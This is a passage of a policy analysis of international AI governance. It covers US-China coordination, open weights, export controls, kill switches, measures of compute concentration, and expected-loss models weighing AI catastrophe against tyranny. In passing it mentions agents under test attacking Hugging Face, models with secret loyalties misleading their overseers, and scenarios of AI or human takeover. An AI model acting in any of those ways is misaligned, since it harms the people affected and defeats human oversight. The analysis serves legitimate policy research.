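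Governments therefore have good reason to settle these terms before anyone knows who will be ahead. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a guaranteed 20 per cent of the power and resources after superintelligence is worth more than a 20 per cent chance of all of them. This is true if the first fifth is worth more to a country than each later fifth, which seems plausible for such enormous amounts. So rivals could all gain by promising to share. But once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer faces a gamble and has no selfish reason to keep its promise.

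The promise therefore has to be binding in advance. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help countries make binding commitments, but countries would need the commitment before one of them had a decisive lead.

### Two states deciding for everyone

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would be the council's first two members. They would appoint the head of the technical body, set its budget and have the power to veto its decisions. They could invite other countries to deliberate but not to vote. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that no agreement can work without these two governments and that a small council can act quickly.

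When decisions must be unanimous, a small council is more likely to act than a large one. If each member independently blocked 10 per cent of necessary decisions, a council of two would act 81 per cent of the time and a council of 15 only 21 per cent. Majority voting would let a larger council act more often, but the United States and China might refuse to join a body that could outvote them.

This efficiency would disadvantage other countries. Their developers would need American and Chinese approval for any training run above 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen H100 chips running at 40 per cent of full speed would reach in less than three weeks. A university in Brazil or India could therefore need permission from two foreign powers for a fairly modest experiment. The technical body could exempt fields such as medicine, but either power could veto the exemption.

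A country that found this unacceptable could stay out, but the coalition would then deny it AI chips. The United States and China would watch each other closely for secret projects, but neither would have much reason to stop the other from using the rules to hold back a third country's AI industry. Scher and colleagues expect the council to grow through negotiation. However, under the consensus rule each new member would add another veto, so the existing members would have a reason to keep the council small.

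### Open weights and wide access

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control who uses the model. Konwinski argues that wide access is also good for safety, because medicine and aviation improved when many people could find and correct mistakes, but he does not want "openness at all costs". He proposes a research commons with public and philanthropic money, frontier-scale compute and access to the best models, though he admits that it could not match the largest companies' budgets.

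Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. If Fable 5's weights had been public in June 2026, the Commerce Department's letter would have achieved very little, because people everywhere would have had copies. Publishing weights therefore limits officials' power over a model, but it also prevents them from withdrawing one that might help someone make a biological weapon. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards by training it further.

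Wide access also makes coordination harder. Three companies could conceivably pause together, but a pause that included everyone able to improve an open model would need something like the research restrictions in the MIRI draft.

Open weights also spread power less than one might expect, because they protect people against losing access to a model without giving them equal capability. A government with a thousand times as many chips as a university can run roughly a thousand times as many copies of the same model, and a published model does not give its users the means to build the next one.

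Forethought suggests a compromise in which the leading developer would have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If developers use 4.5 times as much compute each year and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. Rivals would then never be more than about 11 months behind. If progress accelerated, they would be fewer months behind, and the leader would still have at most ten times their effective compute.

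This would make it harder for one company to dominate, and winning would be worth less. But the leader would also have less time to work on safety before rivals caught up, and thieves would have more copies to steal.

### Export controls

Export controls are meant to keep AI capability concentrated in one group of countries. They probably slow China down and so give the United States more time for safety work, though they are not the only reason Chinese companies have less compute. They also protect American companies from Chinese competition and leave other countries dependent on Washington.

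*GPS-Bench* (2026) includes a simulation of how governments and companies might respond to the American chip controls of 2022. Language models played 13 parties, including the American and Chinese governments, Nvidia, Chinese laboratories and Taiwan. The agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which included members from both the American and Chinese sides, and invested in two rival supply chains. The agent playing China's government treated the controls as a reason to become self-reliant, while agents playing companies in both countries favored adjusting them.

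This is weak evidence. The models were released well after 2022, and their training data probably included China's actual response, so the agents may have been reproducing that response rather than predicting it. Real diplomacy has also been less divided. The controls strain the talks but have not ended them, and Trump and Xi discussed AI in November 2026, three days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions.

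US export controls on chips may damage coordination later if they push China to build a separate supply chain, which would make a future agreement harder to verify. Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, but the offer will be worth less as Chinese chips improve.

### Designs that try to avoid the trade-off

**Dividing authority.** Forethought suggests that a central project could limit itself to training and testing the basic models, then pass them to private companies to adapt and sell. Alternatively, several companies could keep building models while a central body approves each large advance. Either arrangement would separate the people who build AI from some of the people who profit from it or judge it. But a central project would have each new model first, and during very fast progress even a few months of exclusive use might be enough to take over. Under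 the second arrangement, the companies could capture the approving body, or its head could favour the most obedient company.

Governments could also limit only the most dangerous capabilities. Forethought proposes that an international project should restrict AI that automates AI research, while others remain free to build AI for forecasting or ethical deliberation. That would leave much less under central control. But such a narrow restriction may not be technically possible, because a model that reasons well about one subject often reasons well about others.

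**Letting several states stop a project.** Forethought would give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the joint project's data centres. It would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that only six of the nine together could unlock them. The number of states needed to stop a project involves a trade-off of its own. Suppose that each of nine members has a 5 per cent chance of ordering a stop in a false alarm and a 60 per cent chance in a real emergency, and that they decide independently:

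| Members needed to stop the project | It stops in a false alarm | It keeps running in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | Under 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| 5 | Under 0.01% | 27% |

Requiring three members works far better here than requiring one or five, but real allies do not decide independently. If most of them relied on the United States for defence, they might all hesitate when the danger was an American seizure of the project.

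Soldiers who controlled a data centre could also physically disconnect the switches. The model normally has to be decrypted to run, so a host government could try to copy it while it was running, unless the chips prevented this. Encryption also restrains the founders unequally, because six of America's partners could unlock the model without America, and Washington may not accept that.

A multi-sovereign version of the sabotage threats discussed earlier would go further by having an international body put most frontier compute in a few remote sites. Around 30 per cent of its member states could together switch a site off, and states with missiles could destroy one as a last resort, even if someone had captured the body. This would reduce the need to trust any single institution. But a minority could threaten a shutdown to extract favours, only military powers could carry out a strike, and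 a mistaken strike could start a war. The body would also be a very attractive target, because anyone who captured it before its members reacted would control most of the world's compute.

**Spreading the data centres.** Half of the joint project's data centres would be outside the United States, so an American government that seized those at home would lose half of the compute. On the rough figures used earlier for an American slowdown, that would set it back only about three months. A determined government might accept that delay, especially if it already had the finished model. Spreading the sites also gives spies more places to attack.

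**Sharing AI with courts and legislatures.** Developers could be required to give judges, legislators and auditors models as good as those the executive uses. A legislature could then examine a surveillance programme or a military contract as quickly as officials could draw it up. This would not add developers, so it would not make the race harder to slow. But if the executive and its overseers used the same developer's model, a secret loyalty in that model could mislead the overseers too. Good analysis would also be of little help to a court whose orders the police and army no longer obeyed.

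The table lists each measure's likely effects. "Observed" means something similar has already happened, and "argued" means the claim is based on reasoning about incentives or on a proposal's text.

| Measure | Effect on concentrated power | Effect on the race and on coordination |
|---|---|---|
| One national project | Raises it by removing domestic rivals (argued) | Reduces racing at home but may speed up China (argued) |
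| Joint project led by democracies | Lower than with one national project, but the project may outgrow its members (argued) | Fewer rivals, but China may feel threatened (argued) |
| Halt run by the United States and China | Two states decide for everyone (argued) | Slows the main race while both comply (argued) |
| Models available only through their developer | One official can cut off every user (observed) | A dangerous model can be withdrawn (observed) |
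| Open weights | More people can run and adapt models (observed), but few can build the next one (observed) | No recall (observed), and more parties to any agreement (argued) |
| Compulsory sharing of older models | Limits the leader's advantage (argued) | Makes winning less valuable but shortens the lead available for safety (argued) |
| Export controls | Help American companies keep their lead (argued) | China objects but keeps talking (observed); a separate Chinese supply chain would make checks harder (argued) |
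| Kill switches held by several states | Lower it if the switches work and allies act independently (argued) | Make a pause easier, but also blackmail (argued) |
| Data centres in several countries | Make a seizure somewhat more costly (argued) | Little direct effect, but more sites to protect from theft (argued) |
| Equal AI for courts and legislatures | Lowers it while officials still obey them (argued) | Little direct effect (argued) |

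## How each risk would be measured and estimated

Most of the effects just listed are predictions. Checking whether a measure had worked would require comparing the two risks before and after it, but nobody can observe either risk directly, since each is the chance of something that has not happened. People can describe the present by counting chips, comparing models and reading agreements. They can also estimate probabilities, but that takes much more guesswork.

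### Who has the compute

Chips are the easiest thing to count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent.

That is a third of the 15 per cent that The Korea Times gave for China. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) also gives 15 per cent, citing Epoch AI. A fall in China's share may explain part of the difference. The ownership figure also leaves out smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling alone cannot explain the difference. One estimate is that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024, roughly half a per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents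 sold worldwide by the end of 2025. China would have needed over 2 million more H100-equivalents to reach 15 per cent.

Owners are often not users. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, while Google and Meta use many of theirs for advertising, recommendations or cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates what five leading developers were using in December 2025:

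| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

All five frontier labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, and OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). These shares could rise quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20 per cent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and over 80 per cent after five. These growth rates are illustrative, and the two companies would run short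 of chips or money if the rest of the industry could not keep up.

Compute shares also don't measure how well a developer uses its chips. An H100-equivalent measures a chip's top speed in one number format, and a company with better algorithms can get more out of the same hardware.

### The Herfindahl–Hirschman index

Competition authorities often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the percentage shares. Four developers with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market give:

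40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

If a government merged all four developers into one project, the index would reach its maximum of 100² = 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized developers that would produce the same score, so an index of 3,000 is equivalent to three and a third equal developers. Squaring gives large shares more weight. Merging the two largest developers would add 2 × 40 × 30 = 2,400 points, compared with only 400 for the two smallest. The 2023 US merger guidelines classified a market as highly concentrated if its index was above 1,800.

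Epoch AI's central estimates give an index of about 2,200 for the five developers in the table. The ranges around those estimates are too wide to tell whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind has more compute, but this hardly affects the index. Within the ranges, it runs from about 2,100 if compute is divided as evenly as possible to about 2,800 if it is divided as unevenly as possible.

The choice of market matters far more. If the market is all the world's operating AI compute, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly 16 million H100-equivalents, the same five developers contribute only about 325 points, and the total is not much higher if every other user is small. If owners are counted instead of users, the five big American companies contribute at least 1,150 points. An analyst could therefore call AI either highly concentrated or fairly competitive using data on the same chips from the same date.

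Whichever market one chooses, the index is a poor measure of political power. The US Commerce Department had no share of the market for frontier models in June 2026, but a letter from it led Anthropic to cut off every Fable 5 customer. The index would stay the same if a ruler abolished the courts, or if five rival developers began taking orders from one official. It would also be 10,000 for both a dictator's AI monopoly and a joint project that any one of nine governments could shut down.

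### Unreleased models and open-weight models

80,000 Hours notes that companies already use some models without releasing them, and expects access to the best ones to become very limited if they get more dangerous or the market gets less competitive. One way to measure the gap between company and public access is to count the months between a company's first serious use of a model and its release. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the company for the starting date, though embedded evaluators of the kind Amodei proposed could record it.

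The delay also doesn't measure differences in what users may do with a model. Measured by release date, the delay was zero between Fable 5, which was available to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions and was available to a few partners.

The open-weight lag is the time since the best closed model performed as well as the best open-weight model does now. The average gap since January 2026 is 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag on that general index is about four months. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the lag at six to seven months and the top open-weight model as GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. A general index can therefore understate the lag in a skill that would help someone attack a government.

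The lag between published and closed models covers only closed models that people outside the company can test, so it excludes any that developers keep private. It also doesn't account for how many copies of a model each user can afford to run.

### Who can overrule a developer

The indicator closest to power concentration is who can stop a developer's most important decisions, such as whether to train a model, release it, withdraw it or change what it is trained to do. It is also the hardest indicator to quantify. One could list these decisions and record who can stop each one, whether those people would find out in time, whether the developer could dismiss them, and whether they have ever stopped anything.

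The Commerce Department passes the last test. The cloud companies that supply OpenAI and Anthropic could presumably cut them off too, as far as their contracts allow, and Anthropic now rents a whole data centre from its competitor SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that when a cloud company runs a developer's models for other customers, the developer may not control the chips and so may be unable to move them to research. Counting these chips or leaving them out changes the compute estimates by around 10 to 25 per cent.

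A list of the people and institutions able to check an AI developer would overrate checks that exist only on paper and underrate people who have never refused an order but would refuse a sufficiently bad one. It would also have to cover the overseers, because an official who can overrule every developer may be the person to worry about. Political scientists already score how far courts and legislatures constrain the executive in national governments, usually by asking experts on each country. No accepted equivalent exists for AI developers.

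### A ladder of coordination

Coordination between rival states is harder to count than chips, but one can check which forms of it have begun. The ladder below runs from the least to the most demanding:

| Rung | Sign that two governments have reached it | The United States and China in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | Officials responsible for AI meet, and fix a date to meet again | Reached |
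| Incident channel | Both sides name contacts, agree what to report and exchange a test message or a real warning | Agreed, but not known to be working |
| Shared tests | Both sides run the same test on their models and exchange the results | At most a plan |
| Inspections | One side's inspectors enter the other's data centre and have a right to return | None announced |
| Binding limits | A written limit is in force, and a developer changes its plans because of it | None announced |

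Even the lowest measure of coordination, whether talks take place, needs checking. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements from September. The White House said the next exchange in their AI dialogue would take place "by November 2026", and China's State Council said "in November 2026". The two presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, but neither government appears to have announced a separate round of the dialogue.

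InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House gave no starting date for the incident channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says each country would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents at home. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need some technical staff. A new rule requiring such reports in either country would therefore be an early sign of progress.

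Triolo expects that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would meet the threshold. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the focus to be on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would clearly have met Triolo's threshold if the company had been Chinese, but it might not have met Chan's.

The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent's plan to "exchange best practices" on testing, which would not require the two sides to run the same test. Binding limits are further away. According to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, Trump said after meeting Xi in November that both of them favoured at least minimal safeguards, but when a reporter asked what those would be, he replied that they had not discussed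 definitions.

Governments can skip rungs of the ladder. The Biological Weapons Convention and the 1963 test ban set binding limits without inspections, and the unwritten understanding on military AI might do the same. The highest rung reached can therefore be misleading, so it also helps to ask at every rung whether either government has given up anything it wanted.

### Which past cases to count

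A natural way to estimate the chance of an AI agreement is to look at how often similar agreements have worked. The result depends on which cases one includes and what one counts as working. This is the reference-class problem, and the four nuclear and biological cases discussed earlier show how serious it is:

| What counts as success | Baruch Plan | Test ban | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention | Success rate |
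|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments adopted it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 75% |
| The superpowers kept its main prohibition | No | Yes | Yes | No | 50% |
| It greatly slowed the superpowers' own weapons programmes | No | No | No | No | 0% |

Adding one case, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, changes the last row. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of weapons under that treaty, although it collapsed in 2019. Starting from a list of signed treaties is the opposite mistake, because it leaves out every negotiation that failed. Such a list would omit the Baruch Plan, raising the middle row from 50 to 67 per cent.

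Four cases are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample of independent attempts, two successes in four would be compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 93 per cent. They are neither random nor independent, since they are famous and involve the same two superpowers.

Bans on technologies raise the same problem. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* divides moratoria into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became indefinite. The first group contains the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, the 2014 pause on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and a partial American moratorium on genetic screening in 2013. The second contains the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests and the bans on human cloning and on editing inherited genes.

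Counted like this, three of the six lasted. But many countries have their own cloning bans, and if 30 of these counted as separate cases, 32 out of 35 would have lasted, or 91 per cent. The nuclear moratorium could also fairly count as one that collapsed, because the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, two years before the treaty.

Neither 50 nor 91 per cent is much use as a forecast for AI. A country that bans cloning gives up little money or military strength, so its ban is weak evidence about what it would do when both are at stake. A few cases that resemble AI in the ways that matter most, such as commercial value and how easy cheating is to detect, would be a better guide, though they will not yield a precise rate.

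### What people have estimated

The survey that produced the 2047 and 2116 dates for automation also included questions about catastrophe. Its 2,778 respondents, about 15 per cent of those invited, had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, put a similar question to AI specialists and to superforecasters, people with a strong record on shorter-term predictions. Matthew Barnett's estimate concerns long-lasting restrictions on AI. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers lasting tyranny from any cause.

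| Who answered, and when | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, late 2023 | Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species | Median 5% |
| AI researchers, late 2023 | Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | Median 10% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
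| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | Median 0.4% |
| Matthew Barnett, September 2023 | Society legally restricts advanced AI, delaying its spread by more than ten years, with no fixed end date | 10% to 50% |
| Bryan Caplan, 2008 | A totalitarian world government emerges within a thousand years and lasts at least a thousand | 5% |

AI researchers' answers to the two questions show how sensitive such estimates are to wording. Losing control is one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. But the median estimate for losing control was twice as high, perhaps because the wording suggested a concrete way for things to go wrong. All of these answers also predate the events of 2026.

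None of them measures a coordination failure as defined here. The catastrophe questions do not cover whether an agreement would have prevented the disaster. They are also unclear about power concentration, since respondents may disagree about whether a dictator with obedient AI has disempowered the human species.

Barnett set no deadline for the restrictions to begin. He measures the ten years against how fast AI would have spread without regulation, so people could disagree about whether he was right even long afterwards. A range from 10 to 50 per cent at least reflects how little anyone knows.

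Caplan also admits to "guesswork" before giving his 5 per cent estimate, in a passage that Econlib (2008) reproduces. His chapter puts the risk at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall over the next thousand years, and at 25 per cent if it falls to one. This 250-fold difference concerns a single world government, though it is often quoted against strong world institutions. A treaty to inspect data centres would leave nearly 200 countries in place.

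His figures can be checked against each other. Let w be the chance of a world government, and suppose for simplicity that the number of countries either falls to one or does not fall at all. Then:

0.25w + 0.001(1 − w) = 0.05, so w ≈ 0.20

Caplan's 5 per cent estimate implies about a 20 per cent chance that the world unites under one government. Someone who finds that chance too high should lower the 5 per cent, unless they think having fewer countries would be dangerous even without a world government.

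The two quantities that matter most here are the chance that AI lets a few people take lasting control of everyone else and the chance that the United States and China will adopt a binding limit on frontier AI and keep it. Neither has a credible estimate. People can give numbers for both, and forecasting sites can average them, but nobody has a record of predicting such events, because the first has never happened and the second has only a few loose precedents.

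### Breaking the risks into steps

An estimate is easier to criticise if the estimator splits the outcome into steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened. For power concentration, the steps might be that one group gains a large lead in AI, that it takes over a government, and that it ends up making the decisions that matter to everyone. The last step needs its own probability because, as 80,000 Hours points out, no institution today makes all the important decisions, so seizing even the most powerful government would not be enough to reach it.

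The usual mistake is to judge each step separately and multiply the results. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI research speeds up explosively, and that this would make every step more likely. All the numbers here are invented:

| Step | If progress is explosive (20%) | If it is not (80%) | Overall, ignoring earlier steps | Given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group gains a large lead | 70% | 10% | 22% | 22% |
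| It takes over a government | 50% | 5% | 14% | 34% |
| It ends up deciding for everyone | 60% | 10% | 20% | 57% |
| All three | 21% | 0.05% | 0.6% | 4.2% |

Multiplying the overall probabilities of the steps gives 0.6 per cent, but the correct figure is 4.2 per cent. If a group has gained a large lead and taken over a government, progress has almost certainly been explosive, which makes the last step much more likely than its overall probability implies.

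Leaving out a step makes the risk look too high. The example assumes that the AI does what its owners want. If there is only a 50 per cent chance of that, the estimate falls from 4.2 to 2.1 per cent. Leaving out a route to the same outcome makes the risk look too low. The example omits the chance that a ruler seizes power without any lead in AI, which has to be added.

Splitting the outcome into many steps can also make the estimate too low. People rarely give any step a probability above 90 per cent, and ten steps at 90 per cent each multiply to only 35 per cent, even if several of them were nearly certain once the others had happened.

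One could estimate the risk of a coordination failure by multiplying the probabilities that an unrestrained race would end in catastrophe, that a feasible agreement would have prevented it, and that governments would fail to make or keep such an agreement in time. With invented probabilities of 20, 60 and 80 per cent, the result is 9.6 per cent. Leaving out the second probability would raise the result to 16 per cent by including disasters that no agreement could have stopped, which are not coordination failures.

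The correlation could run either way here. If a dangerous race produced frightening accidents first, governments would be more likely to act when they needed to. Failure might then be only 50 per cent likely in those cases, which gives an overall probability of 6 per cent. But if the race were dangerous because progress was very fast, governments would have less time to negotiate. Failure might then be 95 per cent likely, which gives 11.4 per cent.

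## How the two risks would be compared

Governments choose between policies, and every policy carries some risk of both catastrophe and tyranny. So even if catastrophe were twice as likely as tyranny, that alone would not justify slowing AI down. Slowing down would be a bad choice if it cut a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe by one percentage point but raised a 5 per cent risk of tyranny by three.

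Barnett and Scher rated four policies for misuse and war, as well as for lock-in and loss of control. They think an American national project would carry a low risk of misuse and a high risk of war. They rate light regulation high for misuse and medium for war. They rate none of the four policies low on every risk.

Policies with the same name can also differ greatly. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could move AI work from companies to the military, reducing democratic oversight and raising the risk of an AI-assisted coup. Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of a single AGI project matters much more than whether there is one project or several. The comparison should therefore use the versions governments would probably adopt, rather than set an ideal treaty against a realistic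 race.

### A simple model

Let c be the chance that a policy ends in an AI catastrophe such as extinction, and t the chance that it ends in lasting tyranny. C and T are how bad these outcomes are, and D is the cost of delaying AI's benefits. The policy's expected loss is then:

L = cC + tT + D

With C set at 100, each percentage point of catastrophe risk adds one point of expected loss. All the probabilities below are invented.

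Suppose racing has a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and a 5 per cent risk of tyranny, while an agreement would have a 4 per cent risk of catastrophe and a t per cent risk of tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad and delay does no harm, the expected harm is 15 points for racing and 4 + t for the agreement, so the agreement is better as long as its tyranny risk is below 11 per cent. If tyranny is only half as bad as catastrophe, the totals are 12.5 and 4 + t/2, and the limit rises to 17 per cent.

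More generally, if tyranny is b times as bad as catastrophe and delay costs d points, the agreement is better when:

t < 5 + (6 − d)/b

| How bad tyranny is | Delay is free | Delay costs 2 points | Delay costs 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as bad as catastrophe | 17% | 13% | 9% |
| Equally bad | 11% | 9% | 7% |
| Twice as bad | 8% | 7% | 6% |

The limit stays above the 5 per cent for racing in every cell, because the agreement's reduction in catastrophic risk outweighs the harm from delay. So even someone who thinks tyranny is far worse than extinction should prefer an agreement to racing if it adds no risk of tyranny.

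Only differences between the policies matter here, so adding 10 points of tyranny risk to both would leave the ranking unchanged. This is one reason survey estimates of the overall danger do little to settle the choice.

### What delay costs

Bostrom's paper is the most detailed attempt to estimate the harm of delay. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a well-behaved superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing.

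In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, since 1,400 years is roughly how long people would live if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence has a chance x of killing everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

If superintelligence only extended the average remaining life to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk in Bostrom's model would be 33 per cent. Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97 per cent risk. The model compares launching now with never launching, but most people who want a pause would rather launch later.

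His timing model allows for that. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, p₀ the risk of catastrophe today, and r the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The delay that gives people the most expected years of life is:

t* = (1/r) × ln(p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁))

If the number inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. With a 20 per cent risk today, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of 8 months if safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, and 2.6 years if it halves the risk each year. If safety work progresses very fast, the best delay gets shorter again because the work is soon done.

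In the invented example, leaving tyranny aside, cutting the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 4 per cent would be worth a delay of about 2.7 years on Bostrom's assumptions. But his model assumes that the death rate stays constant until launch. If people have 40 years left on average, that rate is 2.5 per cent a year, whereas the real figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year. At something like the real rate, the same cut in risk would be worth a delay of perhaps eight years. Bostrom's simplification therefore makes short delays look about three times as harmful as they are.

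Bostrom also counts only people who are alive now, and says he has set aside other important factors. Anyone who also cares about future generations will give delay much less weight, since extinction would prevent all their lives and a few years' delay would not. In 2003 he argued that, on that view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

Delay also harms some people more than others. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent and safety work halves it each year. By the same formula, someone with 60 years left to live should want to wait about 26 months, someone with 40 years left about 19 months, and someone with 10 years left not at all. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have most to gain from an early launch, so giving their interests extra weight would usually shorten the best delay. He acknowledges that their preferences may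 differ from this calculation, because a grandmother may care more about her grandchildren's safety than about her own chance of living to 1,000.

Bostrom suggests moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. Researchers could then study the actual system and use it to help with safety work, so each month of delay would improve safety more than a month of delay now. Scher and colleagues agree that more capable systems would be better at such research, but object that building them increases the risk of losing control. Bostrom's pause would start too late if the danger arises before deployment, during training or testing, as it did when agents in a test attacked Hugging Face.

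### Whether trying is worthwhile

An agreement may be desirable but unlikely. If it had a 4 per cent risk of catastrophe and a 6 per cent risk of tyranny, it would cost 10 points against racing's 15, a gain of 5. Let p be the chance that an attempt to reach it succeeds, G the gain from success and F the cost of failure. Trying is worthwhile when:

pG > (1 − p)F, or p > F/(G + F)

If failure costs 1 point, the attempt needs a chance of success above one in six. So somebody who is 80 per cent sure that the United States and China will never agree should still want them to try. The answer changes if failure is expensive:

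| What failure might look like | Invented cost | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| Talks collapse and diplomats have wasted their time | 1 point | 17% |
| One side slows down and loses several months | 5 points | 50% |
| A less careful rival takes the lead | 10 points | 67% |
| The rival takes the lead and a war follows | 20 points | 80% |

Policies to slow AI could plausibly fail in harmful ways. Gan models a scenario with two domestic rules, a cap on monthly risk and a ban on using the newest models for AI research. Both make the leading country's own AI safer but raise the risk to the world if its rival keeps racing. They slow the leader most near the end of the race, when its models are most capable and the rival can catch up. Bostrom lists less dramatic failures. For example, an early pause might seem pointless afterwards and make people less willing to pause when it matters.

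Governments can influence how much they would lose if coordination failed. If neither side has to slow down until inspectors have confirmed that the other is doing so, both lose little when talks collapse. A side that stops first in the hope that the other will follow may lose its lead. The calculation therefore supports negotiating much more than stopping alone.

An agreement's chance of success also depends partly on how bad governments think a catastrophe would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) calculates how bad losing control of superintelligence would have to be for a country to prefer pausing to racing, provided its rival also pauses. The leader and the laggard have different thresholds, which depend on how far ahead the leader is. Evidence that AI is dangerous could therefore make an agreement both more valuable and more likely, though only if both governments believe it.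 If governments would refuse oppressive enforcement, an agreement is less likely to succeed but also less likely to end in tyranny.

### What the model hides

The number T doesn't reflect how long a tyranny would last. Extinction is permanent, but a tyranny might collapse after 300 years. People alive today would spend the rest of their lives under either a 300-year tyranny or a permanent one, so the difference hardly matters for them. For someone who cares about the next million years, a 300-year tyranny is a small loss, while a permanent one might be as bad as extinction or worse.

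It is also unclear whether extinction and tyranny belong on one scale. Most people would probably rather live under a dictator than die, so they might put T well below C. But they might change their minds if the dictator tortured people indefinitely. Averaging these possibilities gives a number, but it may not match what anyone believes.

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, considers a related question and leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He argues that developers train AI to be kind and honest, while evolution often rewarded selfishness in people. A person willing to seize the world is also likely to be worse than average, and may be vengeful or sadistic. He admits that an AI that seized power would also be worse than average, since its training must have partly failed, and that future systems will learn more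 from automated tasks than from lessons in kindness. He wrote this in January 2025, when the AI systems of the time seemed to him "really nice and ethical", which is harder to say after the events of 2026.

A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, recalls that several people had already considered the question and concluded the opposite, that human takeover was probably better in expectation. If people who have thought hard about this disagree about which outcome is worse, b could reasonably be above or below 1.

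Reducing the risk of extinction can raise the risk of permanent tyranny, because tyranny can only happen in futures where people survive. Suppose that racing had a 75 per cent risk of extinction and a 5 per cent risk of tyranny. Tyranny would then occur in a fifth of the futures where people survive. If a policy cut the risk of extinction to 8 per cent and left that share unchanged, the risk of tyranny would rise to about 18 per cent, but the policy would still be a huge improvement.

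Both risks also depend on how hard AI is to control, since a would-be dictator needs AI that obeys. Suppose that hard and easy are equally likely, tyranny and catastrophe are equally bad, and delay is free:

| If controlling AI is | Racing: catastrophe + tyranny | Agreement: catastrophe + tyranny | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 19 + 1 = 20 | 7.5 + 10 = 17.5 | Agreement, by 2.5 points |
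| Easy | 1 + 9 = 10 | 0.5 + 10 = 10.5 | Racing, by 0.5 points |
| Average | 10 + 5 = 15 | 4 + 10 = 14 | Agreement, by 1 point |

The agreement is better on average, although it is the wrong choice if AI turns out to be easy to control. If governments could find out how hard AI is to control before choosing, their average loss would be 13.75 points, a quarter of a point less than with the agreement. With these numbers, a long delay just to learn the answer would not be worthwhile.

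### Other ways to decide

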